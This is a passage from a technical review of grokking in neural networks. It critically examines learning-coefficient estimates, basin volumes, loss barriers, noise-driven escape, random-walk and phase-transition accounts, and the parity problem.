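$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta L(\theta) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The number nβ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and γ sets how strongly it stays near θ*. The estimate is

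$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\overline{L} - L(\theta^*)\big),$$

where $\overline{L}$ is the average loss of the sampled weights. With γ = 0, this is easy to check for one weight. For a loss of w², the average loss is 1/(2nβ), which gives an LLC of 1/2. For w⁴ it is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) varied γ and the sampler's step size on the same trained model, and the estimates changed by orders of magnitude. For their main experiments, they fixed nβ = 30 and γ = 5 and ran three chains, each of which discarded 100 steps and recorded 600.

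A short calculation shows why γ has such an effect. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½hw², where h is the curvature. With these settings, a fully converged sampler would count that direction as

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{h}{h+\gamma/(n\beta)} = \frac12\cdot\frac{h}{h+1/6}.$$

The direction contributes 1/2 to the estimate, as in the theory, if h is far above 1/6, and about 3h if h is far below 1/6. When most curvatures are small, the estimate is therefore roughly three times their sum rather than half the number of curved directions.

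### What happens when the weights are rescaled

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures. Their sum, the trace, is a common measure of sharpness, but the trace can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't. In the earlier model f(x) = uvx, with a loss of ½(uv − 1)², every point with uv = 1 computes the same function, but the curvature across the valley is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Similarly, in a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next by the same number doesn't change any output.

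The LLC is 1/2 at every point of this valley. A smooth, reversible change of coordinates multiplies the volume of every tiny region around a given point by nearly the same factor, so it changes c but not λ.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) calculated the exact basin volume in this two-weight case and found that it doesn't depend on the scale either. They leave open whether this holds in higher dimensions. It generally doesn't, because stretching one layer and shrinking the next by the same factor preserves volume only if both layers have the same number of weights. Stretching u tenfold and shrinking v tenfold leaves areas unchanged, but if one layer has 10,000 more weights than the next, doubling the first and halving the second multiplies the exact volume by $2^{10{,}000}$.

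The estimated LLC also loses some of the theoretical invariance, because the pull towards θ* uses ordinary distance. If the loss above is multiplied by 0.01, the curvature is 0.02 at (1, 1) and about 1 at (10, 0.1). The formula for one direction then gives estimates of about 0.05 and 0.43, although the true LLC is 0.5 at both points.

### The LLC during grokking

Cullen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo p. Each hidden unit squared its input, and the loss was squared error. In the main experiment, p was 53, the hidden layer had K = 1,024 units, weight decay was 0.00001 and the training set contained 40% of the addition table. They repeated the run with 100 random seeds.

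The networks soon fitted the training data but generalised much later. On average, the estimated LLC rose to a peak before the transition and then fell as validation accuracy rose, while training accuracy hardly changed. The Hessian trace followed almost the same course until the end of the transition, when it began to rise while the LLC kept falling to a plateau. Their similarity up to that point is consistent with the calculation above, in which directions with little curvature make the estimated LLC roughly proportional to the trace.

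This pattern is well replicated for one task and type of network, and measuring it requires only the training data. But a fall in LLC that accompanies generalisation doesn't show that the LLC causes it. Cullen and colleagues explicitly separate which basin a Bayesian learner would prefer from when training moves there. The LLC is relevant to the first question. The theory doesn't give the length of the delay, because n is the number of training examples, which stays fixed throughout a run.

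They report that runs with higher learning rates had lower LLC peaks and less severe grokking, measured by the average difference between training and validation accuracy over the run. That difference also shrinks if networks generalise in fewer epochs at higher learning rates, so this result doesn't isolate an effect of the LLC.

An earlier hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023), compared generalising networks with memorising ones more directly by estimating the coefficient for fully trained networks of both kinds. For networks that had learned modular addition, the estimate was close to 8p, about twice the 4p expected from theory. For memorising networks, it was close to a constant plus 0.8p², the number of examples they had memorised.

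Ignoring that constant, the two curves cross at p = 10. At p = 25, the value is about 500 for memorising and about 200 for generalising. This agrees with the claim that memorising solutions have the higher LLC, and the different growth rates may explain why larger tables favour the general rule. Nanda and colleagues made a similar guess about weight size when their networks failed to generalise at p = 53.

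However, the memorising networks in this comparison had learned a random operation instead of addition, so they had memorised a different task from the one that groks. Panickssery and Vaintrob also trust the quadratic fit only up to p = 25. They define the coefficient as twice λ, so their absolute numbers can't be compared directly with the formulas of Cullen and colleagues.

The results of the two projects differ on the effect of network size. Panickssery and Vaintrob's LLC estimates were only slightly higher for a network with more than three times as many weights, whereas Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC rose in proportion to the width.

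Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the coefficient during training, and it followed the test loss. A network partway through training is usually not at a minimum, so they let the sampler move only at right angles to the gradient. They warn that these estimates are especially sensitive to the settings. In a comment on *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a reader objected that the curve doesn't clearly mark the start of generalisation, and that the falling training loss might explain the rise in the coefficient.

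### Whether the formulas rank the two basins

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC. For the memorising solution, they treat the first layer as frozen at its random starting values, so only the output layer can adjust. The LLC is then between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For the generalising solution, they let both layers vary and obtain a general value of K(3p − 1)/2. In their main experiment, the numbers are:

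| Quantity | Value for p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Memorising solution, lower bound | about 2,783 |
| Memorising solution, upper bound | 27,136 |
| Generalising solution, general value | 80,896 |
| Half the number of outputs on the training set | about 29,800 |
| Half the number of outputs on the whole table | about 74,400 |

On these figures, the generalising basin's LLC is at least about three times the memorising basin's, which is the opposite of the claimed order.

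Cullen and colleagues do allow for a smaller value. If only $K_{\text{eff}}$ of the hidden units are distinct and active, they replace K by $K_{\text{eff}}$ in the last formula. Against the upper bound for memorisation, the claimed order then requires

$$79\,K_{\text{eff}} < 27{,}136,$$

or at most 343 of the 1,024 units. The appendices don't resolve the matter, because they neither derive nor measure the effective width. The experiments don't settle it either. The final LLC grew in proportion to K, and Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network is not just a narrow one with redundant units. An effective width of less than a third of K, at every K, would still fit that result, but they give no evidence for it.

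Another problem with the general value of 80,896 is that it assumes every change in the quadratic functions the network computes affects the loss. The whole table contains only 2,809 pairs with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 numbers. Under the formula's smoothness conditions, each number can fix at most one direction in weight space, and each fixed direction adds 1/2 to the LLC. The LLC can therefore be at most about 74,400 on the whole table, which is below the general value, and about 29,800 on the training set.

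The comparison is also uneven, because the memorising formula lets only one layer vary, while the generalising formula lets both vary. With both layers free, the network has 162,816 weights for about 59,600 training outputs, so a typical solution of either kind would probably have an LLC near the limit of 29,800. The generalising solution can have a lower LLC only if it is atypical, for instance because many units do the same job, and the formulas don't show how atypical it is.

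The measured LLCs also cannot be used to choose between the formulas, because both pK/2 and K(3p − 1)/2 grow in proportion to K and approximately in proportion to p, consistent with the observed linear growth. The absolute values do not help either. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 27,136 would require the sampled weights to have an average loss about 900 above the minimum, yet a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only about 0.5 per example. Cullen and colleagues treat the absolute estimates as meaningful only up to an unknown scale. The evidence for the order of the LLCs therefore comes from the measured fall during training and the comparison by Panickssery and Vaintrob, not from the formulas.

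### Basin volumes that shrink

Fan and colleagues used the ray method on networks with one hidden layer that learned arithmetic modulo 97. They sent 500 rays from each network and counted weights as inside the basin while the training loss stayed below 0.01. To allow for rescaling, they made the random changes in each layer proportional to the size of that layer's weights.

The networks grokked when trained on about a third of the table. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the basin volume fell steadily, even while test accuracy was flat. The same happened with 31% and 30% of the table, where generalisation took longer. When Fan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits for many more epochs, neither volume nor test accuracy changed much, so long training alone doesn't explain the result.

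A small volume doesn't by itself indicate good or bad generalisation. Networks trained on 60,000 images of digits had smaller basins and generalised far better than networks trained on only 60. Their basins were smaller even when Fan and colleagues measured both groups with the loss on those 60 images. But networks that had also trained on wrongly labelled images had smaller basins too, and they generalised worse.

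Fan and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a large basin, which training finds early, into a small one. That would make the generalising region inaccessible because of its small volume. If Cullen and colleagues are right, a Bayesian learner would prefer the generalising region, and training is slow to reach it. Both accounts predict a delay, so observing a delay doesn't tell us which is right.

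In the sampling by Zhang and colleagues, most solutions generalised on the two tasks that grok. Small individual basins are also compatible with this result because, as Fan and colleagues point out, many small basins can have a large total volume. The density of states measures that total.

### Can both local results be right?

The LLC describes the limit of very small loss tolerances, while a basin volume uses one fixed tolerance, so the two can rank solutions differently. For example, a loss of w² has an LLC of λ = 1/2, and a loss of $10^8w^4$ has λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.01, the first allows an interval of width 0.2 and the second only about 0.006. The intervals are equal at a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, and the solution with the lower LLC has the wider interval only below that tolerance.

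The settings used make this explanation less likely. At nβ = 30, any estimated LLC above 0.3 means the sampled weights' average loss is more than 0.01 above the minimum. So unless Cullen and colleagues' estimates were 0.3 or lower, their sampler explored larger rises in loss than the rays did, though the two losses may not be on the same scale. Fan and colleagues also found similar trends at a threshold of 0.001, but they were comparing training-set sizes, not epochs during grokking. Their absolute threshold can't explain the shrinkage either, because a slight fall in training loss at the centre would give the rays more room before they reached the threshold.

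**Finite radius.** Rays are straight, and valleys usually curve. In the model with uv = 1, the valley is infinitely long, but a ray that leaves (1, 1) along it crosses a threshold of 0.01 after a distance of about 0.53. A sampler can follow the bend, at least until γ pulls it back. The more serious difference is that random rays in high dimensions almost never point along a valley at all. For a quadratic loss, a typical ray has length

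$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon n}{\operatorname{tr}H}},$$

where n is the number of weights and tr H is the trace of the Hessian. A small sample of rays therefore mainly measures average curvature, while the LLC counts the curved directions. Take two invented solutions with 1,000 weights each:

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Curved directions | 800, with curvature 1 | 200, with curvature 10 |
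| Flat directions | 200 | 800 |
| LLC | 400 | 100 |
| Trace | 800 | 2,000 |
| Typical ray for ε = 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Estimated from typical rays, the volume of B is about $10^{199}$ times smaller than that of A. If the flat directions extend one unit from the centre, the actual volume of B is about $10^{410}$ times larger. B has a lower LLC and a larger volume than A, even though its typical rays are shorter.

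Average curvature is a good candidate for explaining the conflict after generalisation, when Cullen and colleagues found a falling LLC and a rising trace. It could also explain the period before the LLC peaks, when both were rising, because a rising trace shortens the rays. During the transition, however, the trace fell with the LLC, so typical rays should have become longer, yet Fan and colleagues found shrinking volumes there too. Average curvature can therefore explain at most part of the conflict, unless the trace behaves differently in Fan and colleagues' networks.

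If all the weights shrink by half and the basin shrinks with them, its ordinary volume falls by a factor of $2^n$, while λ stays the same. Fan and colleagues trained with AdamW at its default settings, which include a small weight decay, so some shrinkage is possible. Scaling the rays by the size of each layer removes the effect only if Fan and colleagues also measure ray length relative to the weights. The weight norm doesn't fall in every network that groks, and they report no control for it, so whether shrinking weights explain a fall in volume remains untested.

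Watanabe's theory concerns the population loss, which is the average loss over all possible inputs. A memorising solution has a low training loss but a high population loss, so at a small enough tolerance the low-loss region would contain no memorising weights. The generalising region would then automatically be measured as larger, but only because the measurement had used the test data.

The choice of loss can also change the LLC of the generalising solution. In the two-weight model, the population error is $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2+\tfrac12w_2^2$. The true rule has an LLC of 1 under this loss and 1/2 under the training error, because the additional inputs constrain $w_2$. This can't explain the conflict, since both teams used the training loss.

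That leaves differences between the networks, the weight scale and the behaviour of the ray estimate as the main possible explanations. Researchers could separate them by using both measures on the same checkpoints, particularly if they also recorded the trace and repeated the run with a fixed weight norm, as Truong and colleagues did. If the rays still shortened while the LLC and the trace fell, average curvature could not explain the shortening. If the volume no longer shrank at a fixed norm, its fall in the original run would mostly reflect smaller weights.

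## Barriers and paths between memorising and generalising solutions

The third premise of the accessibility hypothesis is that some path leads from the memorising solutions to the generalising ones without the loss ever rising. In a large network, each path that researchers try gives only an upper limit on the barrier.

### Straight lines and interchangeable neurons

The simplest path to try is the straight line between two trained networks,

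$$\theta(s) = (1-s)\,\theta_a + s\,\theta_b, \qquad 0\le s\le 1.$$

The linear barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at its two ends. Measuring it requires evaluating the loss at only a few dozen points.

A high linear barrier doesn't prove that there is a real one. Take an invented network with two neurons,

$$f(x) = \max(0, w_1x) + \max(0, w_2x),$$

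which has to learn |x| from the inputs 1 and −1. The loss is the average of half the squared errors. The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both solve the task, and they are really the same network with its neurons in a different order. But halfway between them the weights are (0, 0), the output is always zero and the loss is 0.5.

Researchers can correct for this by reordering the neurons of one network to match the other before they interpolate. In the example, this makes the two networks identical. A layer with 512 neurons has more than $10^{1166}$ possible orders, so a matching algorithm looks for a good order and may miss the best one.

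Curved paths can also be lower than the straight line:

| Network | Barrier on the straight line | Barrier on the best path |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Three neurons, one unused | 0.5 | 0 |

With two neurons, no path avoids the barrier of 0.25, because $w_1$ has to pass through zero, and at that moment the other neuron can handle only positive or only negative inputs. A third neuron removes the barrier. The weights can go from (1, −1, 0) to (0, −1, 1), then to (−1, 0, 1) and then to (−1, 1, 0). On each leg, one neuron takes over from another, and the loss stays at zero.

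This path also shows that training may not follow a low-error path even when one exists. The error gradient is zero everywhere on the path, so it doesn't move the weights along it. A penalty on the squared weights could move them along the first leg, but only as far as (0.5, −1, 0.5), where the sum of squares has fallen from 2 to 1.5. Beyond that point the penalty rises.

### Mode connectivity

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues showed that independently trained real networks are commonly connected by simple curves along which the training loss stays close to zero, a phenomenon known as mode connectivity. Many researchers had expected such networks to sit in separate minima with high barriers between them. The usual search for these paths fixes the two networks as endpoints, joins them by a curve with an adjustable bend, and trains the bend to lower the average loss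 along the curve.

According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), networks along a curve of low training loss between two solutions make different predictions on new inputs, so they represent different functions rather than the same function with different parameters. A path from memorisation to generalisation must also change the test predictions while maintaining a good fit to the training data.

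*Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) found such curves even between networks trained with different methods and starting weights. It also studied a training method that periodically raises the learning rate. Loss often rose along the straight line between two checkpoints from such a run, but the paper found no support for the claim that the method escapes from one local minimum to another. Likewise, a ridge on the straight line between a memorising and a generalising checkpoint does not by itself show that training made such an escape.

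### Measurements on networks that grok

Tian and colleagues tested mode connectivity on a transformer of the kind that groks. They trained pairs of networks independently until both fitted the whole addition table modulo 97, then moved one towards the other a layer at a time, with further training to keep the loss low. Along the path, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%, with little variation over ten repeats. They also joined two networks that fitted the training half of a table for $x^y$. Neither path leads from a memorising solution to a generalising one. The first joins generalising solutions, and the second probably joins memorising ones, because networks of this size rarely generalised on that task.

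*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* measured linear barriers on three other grokking tasks. It branched from 70 baseline runs during the plateau, changed the weight decay for a short period, and then restored it. It took each branch and its baseline at the points where they first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured the test loss at 51 points on the line between them. Early changes often led to a solution separated from the baseline's by a high barrier, while after late changes the barrier was close to zero. In one run that generalised after about 9,600 epochs, the response to the changes had become orderly by about epoch 5,500, and the barriers had dropped at around the same time. These lines, too, join two generalising networks, so they can be used to estimate when a run has largely settled on its solution, but not whether it had to cross a barrier to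 reach it.

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, came closest to the measurement needed to test the hypothesis. They trained a two-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and plotted the loss along lines from the network at each epoch towards the network just after grokking. When they trained on 30% of the possible equations, the plots showed two minima of the training loss, only one of which was also a minimum of the validation loss. Notsawo and colleagues suggest that the network sits in the other minimum while it memorises and groks when it escapes.

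The plots can't establish this, because the lines are straight. Notsawo and colleagues also rescaled each part of the direction separately to match the size of the corresponding weights, so the line generally misses its target. For example, the direction from (1, 1) to (4, 1.1) is (3, 0.1). Rescaling changes it to (1, 1), and a line from (1, 1) in that direction never reaches (4, 1.1).

At the top of the lowest pass over a smooth barrier, the loss curves downwards along the path, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Notsawo and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue stayed near zero during training and became negative only during sudden spikes in the loss. If the network crossed a barrier, it probably did so during a spike. They themselves conclude that the network moves through a "perturbed valley" with steep sides and a nearly flat floor.

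They also propose that early oscillations of the training loss predict grokking. They trained on half the table across a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and found that a map of oscillation strength in the first 400 steps looked similar to a map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. But they counted every run that generalised as grokking, so the oscillations may predict generalisation within 10,000 steps rather than a long delay before it. The network also memorised the data in under 300 steps, so the first 400 steps include the start of the plateau.

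Oscillations are also weak evidence of a barrier. For a loss of ½hw² with curvature h, each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If ηh is above 2, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and the loss rises. Oscillations therefore indicate that the valley is steep for the chosen learning rate, and they would appear even in a valley with no barrier along its floor.

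Nobody seems to have published a minimum-loss path from a memorising network to a generalising one. But every run that groks is a path between the two, and its highest training loss after memorisation sets an upper limit on the barrier. In the baseline run of Tian and colleagues, training accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 1,000, when the training loss was about 0.002. The loss had fallen to about 0.0002 by the time validation accuracy approached 99%. The run used no weight decay, so these losses include no penalty on the weights. The curve has brief spikes, so the path isn't strictly downhill, but the loss trended down between them. The run is better evidence for a downhill route than any of the straight-line paths.

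### Three pictures of a slow passage

The network could take a long time to reach the generalising region for at least three reasons. It could drift down a gentle slope, wait for noise to carry it over a barrier, or wander at random through a narrow part of a flat set. These pictures predict different delays:

| | Drift | Noisy barrier crossing | Random walk in a corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps needed | Inversely proportional to slope and learning rate | Exponential in barrier height divided by noise | Proportional to the square of the distance |
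| Effect of halving the learning rate | Doubles the delay | Squares the slowdown caused by the barrier | Quadruples the delay |
| Without noise | Still arrives | Never arrives | Never arrives |
| Spread of delays, relative to their mean | Small if runs start alike | About 100% | About 80% |

"Squares the slowdown" means that a barrier that slows the passage by a factor of 100 slows it by a factor of 10,000 when the learning rate is halved. The random-walk column assumes that the noise in each step is proportional to the learning rate and that the walk starts at a closed end of the corridor.

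Several results reported earlier bear on these predictions. Nanda and colleagues' network grokked without minibatch noise, since it trained on the whole training set at every step. Across Truong and colleagues' 60 seeds, the delay varied by only about 19% of its mean. A single noisy crossing or a random walk along one corridor would produce more variation, but a sequence of about 28 similar barriers would produce the same spread. Their learning-rate experiment is less clear, because the 120-fold slowdown lies between the 20-fold slowdown expected from drift and the 400-fold slowdown expected from a random walk.

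The short changes in weight decay provide a further test. If weight decay λ sets the speed of the drift, then raising it by Δλ for τ epochs should bring generalisation forward by

$$\frac{\tau\,\Delta\lambda}{\lambda}$$

epochs, whenever the change occurs. In the later part of the plateau, the measured shift did become nearly proportional to Δλ, in both directions. Early in the plateau there was no stable pattern, so the drift picture fits only once the network has settled into a particular valley. The weight norm in the main task also stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation for the whole plateau. If the network was drifting, the movement wasn't a simple shrinking of all the weights.

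### Waiting for noise to cross a barrier

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, built a case in which a network does have to cross a barrier. They trained linear networks with three layers to learn two features of the data. For a feature of true strength c that the network has learned with strength a, the loss with the penalty is

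$$\tfrac12(a-c)^2 + \tfrac{3\beta}{2}\,a^{2/3},$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. The power 2/3 arises because the signal passes through three layers, each of which needs a weight of $a^{1/3}$. Near a = 0, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so a network that hasn't learned the feature at all sits in a local minimum. The complexity penalty creates this barrier, whereas in the accessibility hypothesis it helps the network leave the memorising region.

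With β = 0.32, Ersoy and Wiesner compared three kinds of start:

| Start | Time to learn both features |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | About 10 epochs |
| Trapped with one feature learned | About 5,500 epochs |
| Trapped with neither learned | More than 10,000 epochs |

The trapped starts came from first training under a stronger penalty. They show that a barrier can cause a very long delay that ends suddenly, but networks trained from ordinary starting weights never got stuck behind this barrier, and those are the starts that an explanation of grokking needs to cover.

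Another run used only 25 examples to train a trapped network. The test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell close to it. This looks more like grokking, although a linear network can't memorise such noisy data, and the training error fell at the same time as the test error.

If noise drives the escape, the waiting time should follow the Arrhenius law from chemistry,

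$$\ln \tau = \ln \tau_0 + \frac{\Delta E}{T}, \qquad T \propto \frac{\eta}{B},$$

where ΔE is the height of the barrier, T the strength of the noise and B the batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner measured the waiting time at five learning rates, with 50 seeds each, and the linear fit had an R² of 0.991. On the same plot, times that were simply inversely proportional to the learning rate would give an R² of about 0.91. The result therefore favours a noisy crossing, but with only five points the margin is modest.

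The barrier heights are less reliable. Ersoy and Wiesner calculate a barrier of about 0.003 with its top at a ≈ 0.41, and infer an effective barrier of 0.15 from the waiting times. But for c = 0.8 and β = 0.32, their formula gives a barrier of about 0.028 with its top at a ≈ 0.09. It also gives a loss of about 0.34 for the state with the feature learned, compared with 0.32 for the trapped state, so the network would be escaping to a slightly worse solution.

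They attribute the gap between the calculated and effective barriers to the shape of the pass in the network's many other dimensions. In the standard formula, however, that shape multiplies the waiting time by a factor that doesn't depend on the noise. This factor moves the Arrhenius line up or down without changing its slope, which determines the effective barrier. An error in the estimated noise scale is a simpler possible explanation.

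### A random walk on the flat set

Kozyrev (2025), in *How to explain grokking*, offers a formula for the delay that needs no barrier in the loss. While the network is memorising, the gradient points in a consistent direction, so the distance it travels is proportional to the number of steps t. Once the training error is zero, the gradient vanishes and only noise moves the weights. They then perform a random walk, in which the typical distance from the start grows as √t. If both stages cover similar distances, then

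$$\sqrt{t_{\text{grok}}} \approx t_{\text{mem}}, \qquad t_{\text{grok}} \approx t_{\text{mem}}^2.$$

In the division run of Power and colleagues, memorisation took about 10³ steps and generalisation about 10⁶, exactly as the formula predicts. Other runs don't agree:

| Run | Steps to memorise | Steps to generalise | Square of the steps to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues, division | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
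| Tian and colleagues, addition | about 1,000 | under 150,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Nanda and colleagues, addition | 1,400 | 10,000 | 1,960,000 |
| Notsawo and colleagues, addition | under 300 | about 7,000 | up to 90,000 |
| Truong and colleagues, p = 97 | 736 | 1,686 | 541,696 |
| Truong and colleagues, p = 53 | 250 | 2,336 | 62,500 |

Weight decay could have shortened some of these delays, but the runs in the top two rows didn't use it. In Truong and colleagues' runs, the networks that memorised sooner generalised later, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

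The derivation has several weak assumptions. One is that a random step is as long as a gradient step. If a gradient step has length c and a random step has length σ, the result is

$$t_{\text{grok}} \approx \left(\frac{c}{\sigma}\right)^2 t_{\text{mem}}^2,$$

so random steps a tenth as long would make the delay 100 times longer. The original formula also depends on the unit of time. If an epoch has ten steps, 10³ and 10⁶ steps become 100 and 100,000 epochs, and 100,000 is not the square of 100.

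Kozyrev also assumes that the noise has constant strength. The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples. With squared error, all those gradients are zero once the network fits every example exactly, so the noise disappears where the random walk is supposed to happen. With cross-entropy, some noise remains, but it shrinks as the fit improves. Dropout or added noise could keep the walk going.

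There is also no separate reason to expect equal distances in the two stages. Kozyrev's explanation of the effect of training-set size makes a general square law unlikely. He argues that each new example removes the same percentage of the zero-error set. The entropy of the region where the walk begins then falls in proportion to the number of examples, and the time to leave it falls exponentially. This agrees with the steep effect of data that Power and colleagues observed. But their memorisation time changed far less than their generalisation time, so the square law could hold only for some training-set sizes, if any. Notsawo and colleagues fitted the generalisation time with a power of the training fraction plus a constant, rather than an exponential.

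*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* tested more directly whether the weights wander. It compared the length s of the path with the straight-line distance R from its start, using the relation

$$R^2 \propto s^{\alpha}, \qquad D = \frac{2}{\alpha}.$$

The fractal dimension D is 1 for a straight path and 2 for a random walk. In a one-layer transformer that learned x² + y modulo 67, D fell to about 1 when the network had memorised the training data and stayed there for a long time. The paper also reports that when copies of the network were made at epoch 100 or 1,000 and slightly different noise was added to each, their weights remained almost perfectly correlated for a long time.

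These networks were therefore not moving at random during the delay. The experiment made drift easier to detect, though, because it used the whole training set at every step, without dropout, and added only tiny noise. It also measured movement over windows of 20 epochs, and a path that is straight over 20 epochs can wind over thousands. Notsawo and colleagues found that two directions accounted for more than 98% of the variance of the weights during training, compared with about 76% for a pure random walk in very many dimensions. This also suggests that the movement was not random, but their figure includes the early descent, which may have produced most of the variance.

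*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* presents the slow, straight and repeatable movement as evidence for Zhang and colleagues' comparison with glass, but drift down a gentle valley would have the same three properties.

### Whether grokking is a phase transition

If grokking were a first-order transition, that would suggest a barrier between memorising and generalising states. Boiling is a first-order transition. Liquid and vapour can exist side by side, and a barrier separates the two states.

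Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive such a transition mathematically. They study networks trained with noise and weight decay until their statistics no longer change. The transition occurs as the amount of data, the noise or the width changes, not as training time passes. One task is modular addition. In the other, the target is the sum of a linear term and a small cubic term in the input's component along a fixed direction w\*.

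For a neuron with input weights w, the important quantity is the overlap Φ = w·w\*. The probability of a given overlap is approximately proportional to $e^{-d\,S(\Phi)}$, where d is the number of input dimensions, so neurons collect around the lowest points of S. What happens depends on

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N},$$

where n is the number of training examples, σ² the strength of the noise, N the width and σ_a² the scale of the output weights. When u is small, the only minimum is at Φ = 0, and no neuron has learned the direction. At u ≈ 30.2, for a cubic coefficient of −0.3, two further minima near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become equally deep. Some neurons then specialise in the direction while others don't, much as droplets form in vapour. With more data, all the neurons specialise. Because u depends on n², 10% more examples raise it by 21%.

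A hump in S separates the minima, and the factor d makes it harder to cross in larger problems. This is a good theoretical reason to expect barriers when a neuron learns a new feature. But S depends on both how many weight settings have a given overlap and how well they fit, so a hump in S isn't necessarily a hump in the training loss. Rubin and colleagues don't calculate how long a crossing takes. Their main approximation also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. In experiments with finite data, they confirm that neurons still specialise when the two errors differ.

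Bi and colleagues looked for a true transition in trained transformers. Any finite system changes smoothly, so they tested whether the change sharpens as the problem grows. Their main runs covered addition tables for 13 primes, with ten training fractions for each. At the end of training, they measured how strongly the network's internal representations concentrated in a few directions:

$$m = \ln\frac{\text{variance in the five largest directions}}{\text{variance in all the others}}.$$

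From the values across seeds they calculated a Binder cumulant,

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\,\langle m^2\rangle^2}.$$

In physics, curves of U for different system sizes cross at the same point if there is a true transition. Here they crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39. In a second set of runs, with six primes up to 397 and fractions closer to the crossing, the curves crossed at about 0.42, and the spread of the crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019.

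They also compared two curves for how the largest variation between seeds grows with the prime. A power law, which keeps growing, fitted better than a curve that levels off. Its Akaike information criterion (AIC) was lower by 11.4 points in the main runs and 16.8 in the second set. If the fits used every prime, the curve that levels off left about 2.4 times as much squared error in the main runs and 16 times as much in the second set. This is good evidence against that particular curve, but other smooth changes might fit better.

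The evidence on the type of transition conflicts. In the second set, the lowest value of U became negative for the two largest primes and extrapolated to −0.67, which is typical of a first-order transition. But two coexisting states should split the values of m into two groups across seeds, and the values formed only one. Bi and colleagues therefore leave the question open.

The cumulant also depends on where m is zero, which is a weakness here. The logarithm makes m zero when the five largest directions hold exactly half of the variance, which is an arbitrary choice. If m varied normally around zero, U would be 0 without any coexisting states. The experiment supports a change that sharpens with problem size, but it gives no direct evidence of a barrier and does not show how long a single run takes to generalise.

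### Jumping by swapping weights

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* also tests whether large random jumps shorten the delay. It uses Monte Carlo swaps, a method physicists use to bring simulated glasses to equilibrium. Whenever a layer's path became nearly straight, with a fractal dimension below 1.1, the algorithm exchanged the values of random pairs of weights in that layer. The number of pairs was 1% of the number of weights in the layer. If the training loss rose above its value at the start of training, the algorithm undid the swap.

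Across 20 runs, networks trained with Adam and swaps generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW with a tuned weight decay. Swaps don't change the weight norm, so the swaps themselves didn't make the network simpler by that measure. Adding large random noise to the weights also shortened the delay, so exchanging values isn't essential.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't show that the networks tunnelled through a barrier. The paper accepts the claim of Zhang and colleagues that no entropy barrier exists, and attributes the speed-up to wider exploration. But the experiment can't rule out a barrier either, because the swaps are large enough that they could carry a network over a high barrier or a long way across a flat region. If the weights in a layer are independent with a mean of zero, exchanging this many pairs moves the layer by about 20% of its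 norm. The limit on the loss is also very loose. A network that guesses evenly among 67 answers has a loss of about 4.2, while one that has memorised its training data has a loss close to zero.

A stricter limit would help separate the two explanations. If swaps that keep the training loss near its current value still shortened the delay, the networks wouldn't need to cross high loss to generalise sooner. If only swaps that raised the loss shortened the delay, a barrier would be more likely, although the stricter limit would also accept fewer swaps, which could also explain the difference.

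## How strongly early gradients point to the general solution

Gradient descent can take a long time to reach a region even if the region takes up much of the low-error set and has no barrier in front of it. It follows the local slope, so it makes little progress toward the general solution if the early gradients barely point there. Parity is the clearest example, because a partly correct rule does no better than a completely wrong one.

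### No credit for a near miss

If we write each bit as 1 or −1, the parity of a set S of k relevant bits is their product,

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i\in S} x_i.$$

Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3, and a learner predicts the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying its answer by the correct one gives $x_3x_4$, which is 1 as often as −1, so the learner is right half the time, as it would be with three wrong bits. In general, the parities of two different sets of bits have zero correlation.

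For k = 3, there are 286 possible sets among 13 bits and 9,880 among 40. With 20 random training examples, the chance that any of the 9,879 wrong sets fits them all is below 1%. So a few examples are usually enough to determine the rule, and the difficulty lies in finding it. In general, about k log n examples determine the rule, but a method that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs on the order of $n^k$ such averages (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*). Solving the parity equations directly is much faster, as long as no labels are wrong.

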